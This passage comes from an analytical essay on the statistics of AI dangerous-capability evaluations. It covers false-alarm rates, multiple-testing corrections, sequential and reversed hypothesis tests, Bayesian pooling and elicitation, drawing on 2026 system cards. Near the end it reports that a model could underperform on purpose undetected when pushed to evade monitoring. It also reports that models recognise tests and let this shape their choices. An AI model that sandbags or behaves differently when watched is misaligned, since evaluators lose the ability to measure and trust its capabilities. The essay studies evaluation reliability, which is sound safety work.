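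Chance cannot plausibly explain the scores on virology and unpublished protocols. The result on tacit knowledge is less certain. Its p-value of 0.03 is significant under an uncorrected 5% test and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but not under a Bonferroni correction, which requires 0.0125 or lower.

How OpenAI treats refusals affects the result more than the correction does. Astra answered 38 of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions correctly and refused or only partly answered another 16. Counting those 16 as correct raises the score by 27 percentage points, about five standard errors. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its own tests, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%, and a p-value of 0.20.

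The thresholds are also estimates. The 36.4% for unpublished protocols comes from 12 experts. If they were a random sample, there is a 7% chance that even the best of them scored below the true 80th percentile. A p-value that treats 36.4% as exact does not account for this uncertainty, or for the grouping of the 156 questions by protocol (three from each of 52), though the grouping matters less here. With a correlation of 0.3 within protocols, the p-value for the unadjusted score would rise from about 0.001 to 0.007.

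OpenAI ran four tests of biological design for "Critical", the next level up. It set one threshold with guidance from internal and external experts and the other three, which it says were difficult to set, partly from a survey of 14 experts. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four tests. On one protein test, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.30. The 0.40 is the higher of two results from different versions of Astra. Reporting the higher result makes a false alarm more likely and a miss less likely. That is a reasonable preference when looking for danger, but it changes the error rate of any p-value based on that score.

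### When one success is enough

OpenAI's Critical level for hacking has no percentage threshold. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI rated Astra Critical after automated benchmarks and a few long, supervised attempts on real software. In one attempt, Astra developed a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. Experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release, so OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack. Astra succeeded after another 12 hours.

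If the null hypothesis is that a model cannot do something at all, a single genuine success refutes it. A mistake in the test can still produce a false alarm, although luck cannot. If OpenAI had stopped after the first browser attack, it would have counted a success against a target that was easier than intended. The rating also required judgement, because one browser and one operating system are not enough to support a claim about "many" systems.

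The benchmarks have similar problems. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI gives Astra five attempts at each and awards full marks if any attempt gains full control. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that it remembered some old flaws. In one case Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and used a different one from memory. The score can also exceed the success rate for single attempts, because a model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a task has a 67% chance of at least one success in five. An evaluator who applied a threshold meant for single attempts to this score would raise too many false alarms.

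On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges and Sol solved one. This is strong evidence that Astra is better at hacking, but without a threshold it does not establish that Astra is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess High or Critical levels from "additional informational assessments". If a developer makes this division before testing, only the tests used to assess those levels need a correction for multiple testing.

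### Borrowing by judgement

Companies use results from related models, but without a formula. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model cannot provide the level of help with novel biological weapons that Anthropic calls CB-2. Part of the reasoning is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 places it behind the company's more capable models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct jump in biological capabilities.

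This is sensible, and the new models were also tested directly. But nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate of such a judgement, or its chance of missing a danger. Like a pooling model, it can also be wrong when a new model differs sharply from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones, and lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations. Capability ratings can change quickly too. In September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was below its High threshold on a test of debugging AI research. By 18 November, OpenAI had rated the successor High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

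According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an Anthropic system card, the version of Anthropic's safety policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. A p-value can inform a decision under this policy, but the error rate of one test can't be taken as the error rate of the decision.

### What the published Bayesian tools pool

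HiBayES, a framework published in 2025, analyses evaluation data after collection, using hierarchical models that partially pool information across attempts, questions and tasks. AISI's *Knowing When to Stop* credits it with better-calibrated uncertainty than conventional methods, but this does not guarantee a false-alarm rate for each model.

AISI's tool, optstop, uses similar statistical models to decide when to stop testing. It pools the questions within a group, which is usually one AI model on one task, and treats each group separately. Related AI models therefore don't affect each other's estimates if the evaluator puts them in different groups. The tool stops testing a group when the 97% credible interval for its success rate is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. This interval has a 97% probability of containing the true rate if the prior and the statistical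 model are right. The tool can also stop when more data would hardly narrow the interval.

AISI tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials. It ran all the trials and recorded when optstop would have stopped. The tool would have skipped between 57% and 97% of them, and between 59% and 84% in the settings where answers were marked right or wrong. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. This is good evidence that the tool preserves scores, but it does not establish how often a model just below a danger threshold would score above it.

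Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because a run of failures narrows the interval and testing may end before the first success. As a safeguard, when the estimated success rate is below 1%, AISI multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. With a 5-point limit, the real interval must be narrower than 1 point. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, so AISI checked it separately. The safeguard would not apply for a developer with a 10% threshold whose AI model appears to succeed 3% of the time.

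*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive testing method that does not use pooling. Each prompt has its own prior, and the method needs no data from other models. After every attempt, it chooses the prompt whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts have a success rate above a chosen level. On two benchmarks for AI agents, with 15 and 27 tasks, the method took 43% to 44% fewer attempts than spreading attempts evenly across the tasks. It gave little advantage on a set of harmful requests that the model nearly always handled in the same way.

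Kher and colleagues point out that the posterior distribution remains valid when earlier results determine what to test next. This Bayesian validity does not limit the rate of false alarms. Suppose an evaluator starts with a uniform prior and flags a task once the posterior probability of a success rate above 10% exceeds 95%. One success in the first two attempts is enough to flag the task. If the true rate is exactly 10% and the evaluator checks after every attempt, the chance of a false alarm within five attempts is 21%. This example uses no pooling model, so the excess over 5% comes entirely from the prior and the repeated checks.

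*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to compare the hazardous knowledge of 12 commercial models. The method gives each question a difficulty and each model an ability, with a standard error. This makes scores easier to compare, but a ranking doesn't show whether any one model exceeds a danger threshold.

### Showing that a capability is absent

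A company that wants to release a model has to show that the model's success rate is below the threshold. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore reverse the test. Their null hypothesis is in effect that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold, and it is rejected only if the model succeeds few enough times.

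Reversing the null hypothesis makes the dangerous error, clearing a model that has the capability, the type I error. The test limits the probability of this error to 5%, however few attempts the developer runs. With few attempts, a harmless model may fail to get clearance, so the developer has a reason to run more. Under the original null hypothesis, the developer benefits from running few attempts, because a dangerous model will probably go unflagged.

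With a 10% threshold, the exact binomial test requires the following numbers of attempts.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 2% | True rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 56% | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 77% | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 88% | 41% |
| 3 | 76 | 93% | 47% |

Some results reject neither of the two null hypotheses. With 40 attempts, a model is flagged as dangerous if it succeeds eight or more times and cleared only if it never succeeds, so one to seven successes support neither conclusion. A developer should decide in advance what to do with a model in that range, since treating it as safe would bring back the problem that the reversed test is meant to solve.

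When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluation data, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A model that fails all ten of its attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%. Anthropic ran three trials in each ExploitBench environment, and if all three fail, the limit is 63%.

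Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test to reduce the number of attempts. The developer chooses a threshold success rate and a lower, clearly harmless one, and updates the ratio of their likelihoods after every attempt. If these rates are 10% and 2%, each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio of 2% to 10% by 0.98/0.90 ≈ 1.09, and each success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. The developer clears the model when the ratio reaches 18 and stops without clearing it when the ratio falls to about 0.1. With these limits, a model with a 10% success rate has about a 5% chance of being cleared, and a model with a 2% success rate has about a 90% chance.

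Thirty-four failures in a row clear a model, and an early success adds about 19 to the number of failures needed. By the standard approximation, testing a model with a true success rate of 2% takes about 46 attempts on average, compared with 76 in a fixed test with similar power. This 39% reduction is close to the maximum of 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for models without the capability.

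They also provide Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several capabilities. With ten capabilities, Bonferroni raises the number of failures needed to clear a model on each one from 29 to 51. A developer that publishes a separate claim of absence for each capability needs a correction, because it has ten chances of error. No correction is necessary if the developer releases the model only when all ten tests clear it, because a wrong release then requires the model to be cleared on a capability it has, and the test for that capability alone limits the probability to 5%. The simple Simes test would be of little use for this release decision, because it could show only that at least one of the ten capabilities is absent.

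Results from related models cannot reduce the number of attempts needed in a single reversed test with a fixed sample size. The Karlin–Rubin theorem applies in both directions, so the ordinary test on the number of successes is still the most powerful. Developers could instead clear models on a posterior probability, which formalizes the argument that a new model is probably safe because the last one was. This requires less evidence when the sibling models are safe, but it gives up the error-rate guarantee. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 10% and siblings averaging 4%, a rule that clears a model once the probability of danger is below 5% would clear a model exactly at the threshold 9% of the time.

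### Does measurement matter more?

Critics of company reports have focused more on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, than on error rates. A developer may give the model poor tools, too little time or too few attempts. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Differences this large matter far more than the difference between a p-value of 0.04 and one of 0.06.

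Suppose a model could succeed 30% of the time, but poor elicitation reduces this to 8% in the test. With a 10% threshold, the chance of flagging it in 40 attempts falls from 94% to about 1%. With 400 attempts, the chance is under 0.1%, because more attempts only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Pooling would not help if the developer tested the sibling models with the same inadequate tools, because their scores would be too low as well.

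A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI reports that Astra could do this undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, but has not found that it does so unprompted. Models also increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that a judge found Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from one set of audits. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The audits concerned alignment, but capability scores have the same problem if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

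Companies try to measure the most a model can do. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI described running capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. OpenAI also tests versions of Astra trained to be helpful without refusing, and SecureBio tests versions without biological safeguards. A better method might still raise the score further.

The objection is right about clearing models, because under the reversed null hypothesis, weak elicitation raises the rate of the dangerous error. A model with a true success rate of 10% under good conditions has a 4.7% chance of failing 29 times in a row and being cleared. If poor tools halve its success rate, that chance rises to 23%, and if it succeeds only 1% of the time, to 75%. The exact test is still valid, but only for the performance that the developer managed to elicit.

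The objection is weaker when a test flags a model. Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance lower the score. If a model's best possible success rate is at or below the threshold, its rate in a poor test is too, so the false-alarm rate stays within its limit. A flag from a valid test is therefore good evidence of danger even when the elicitation was bad. Errors that raise the score, such as remembered answers, refusals counted as successes and lenient graders, can push the false-alarm rate above its limit. In FUSE, the automated judge gave scores 18 to 24 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, so Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models.

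Developers also need a known false-alarm rate, however good their measurement is. Even with perfect elicitation, a harmless model can succeed several times by luck, and a developer with hundreds of tests will see this happen. If a rule's false-alarm rate might be 1% or 37%, depending on the other models in the family, nobody can tell how surprising its flags are. Extra attempts and a valid test deal with luck, while better tools, independent graders and a serious effort to get the model's best performance deal with bias. A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between the two. If a model scores 5% but its true success rate might be 100%, improving the tools is a better use of the next hour than running more attempts.
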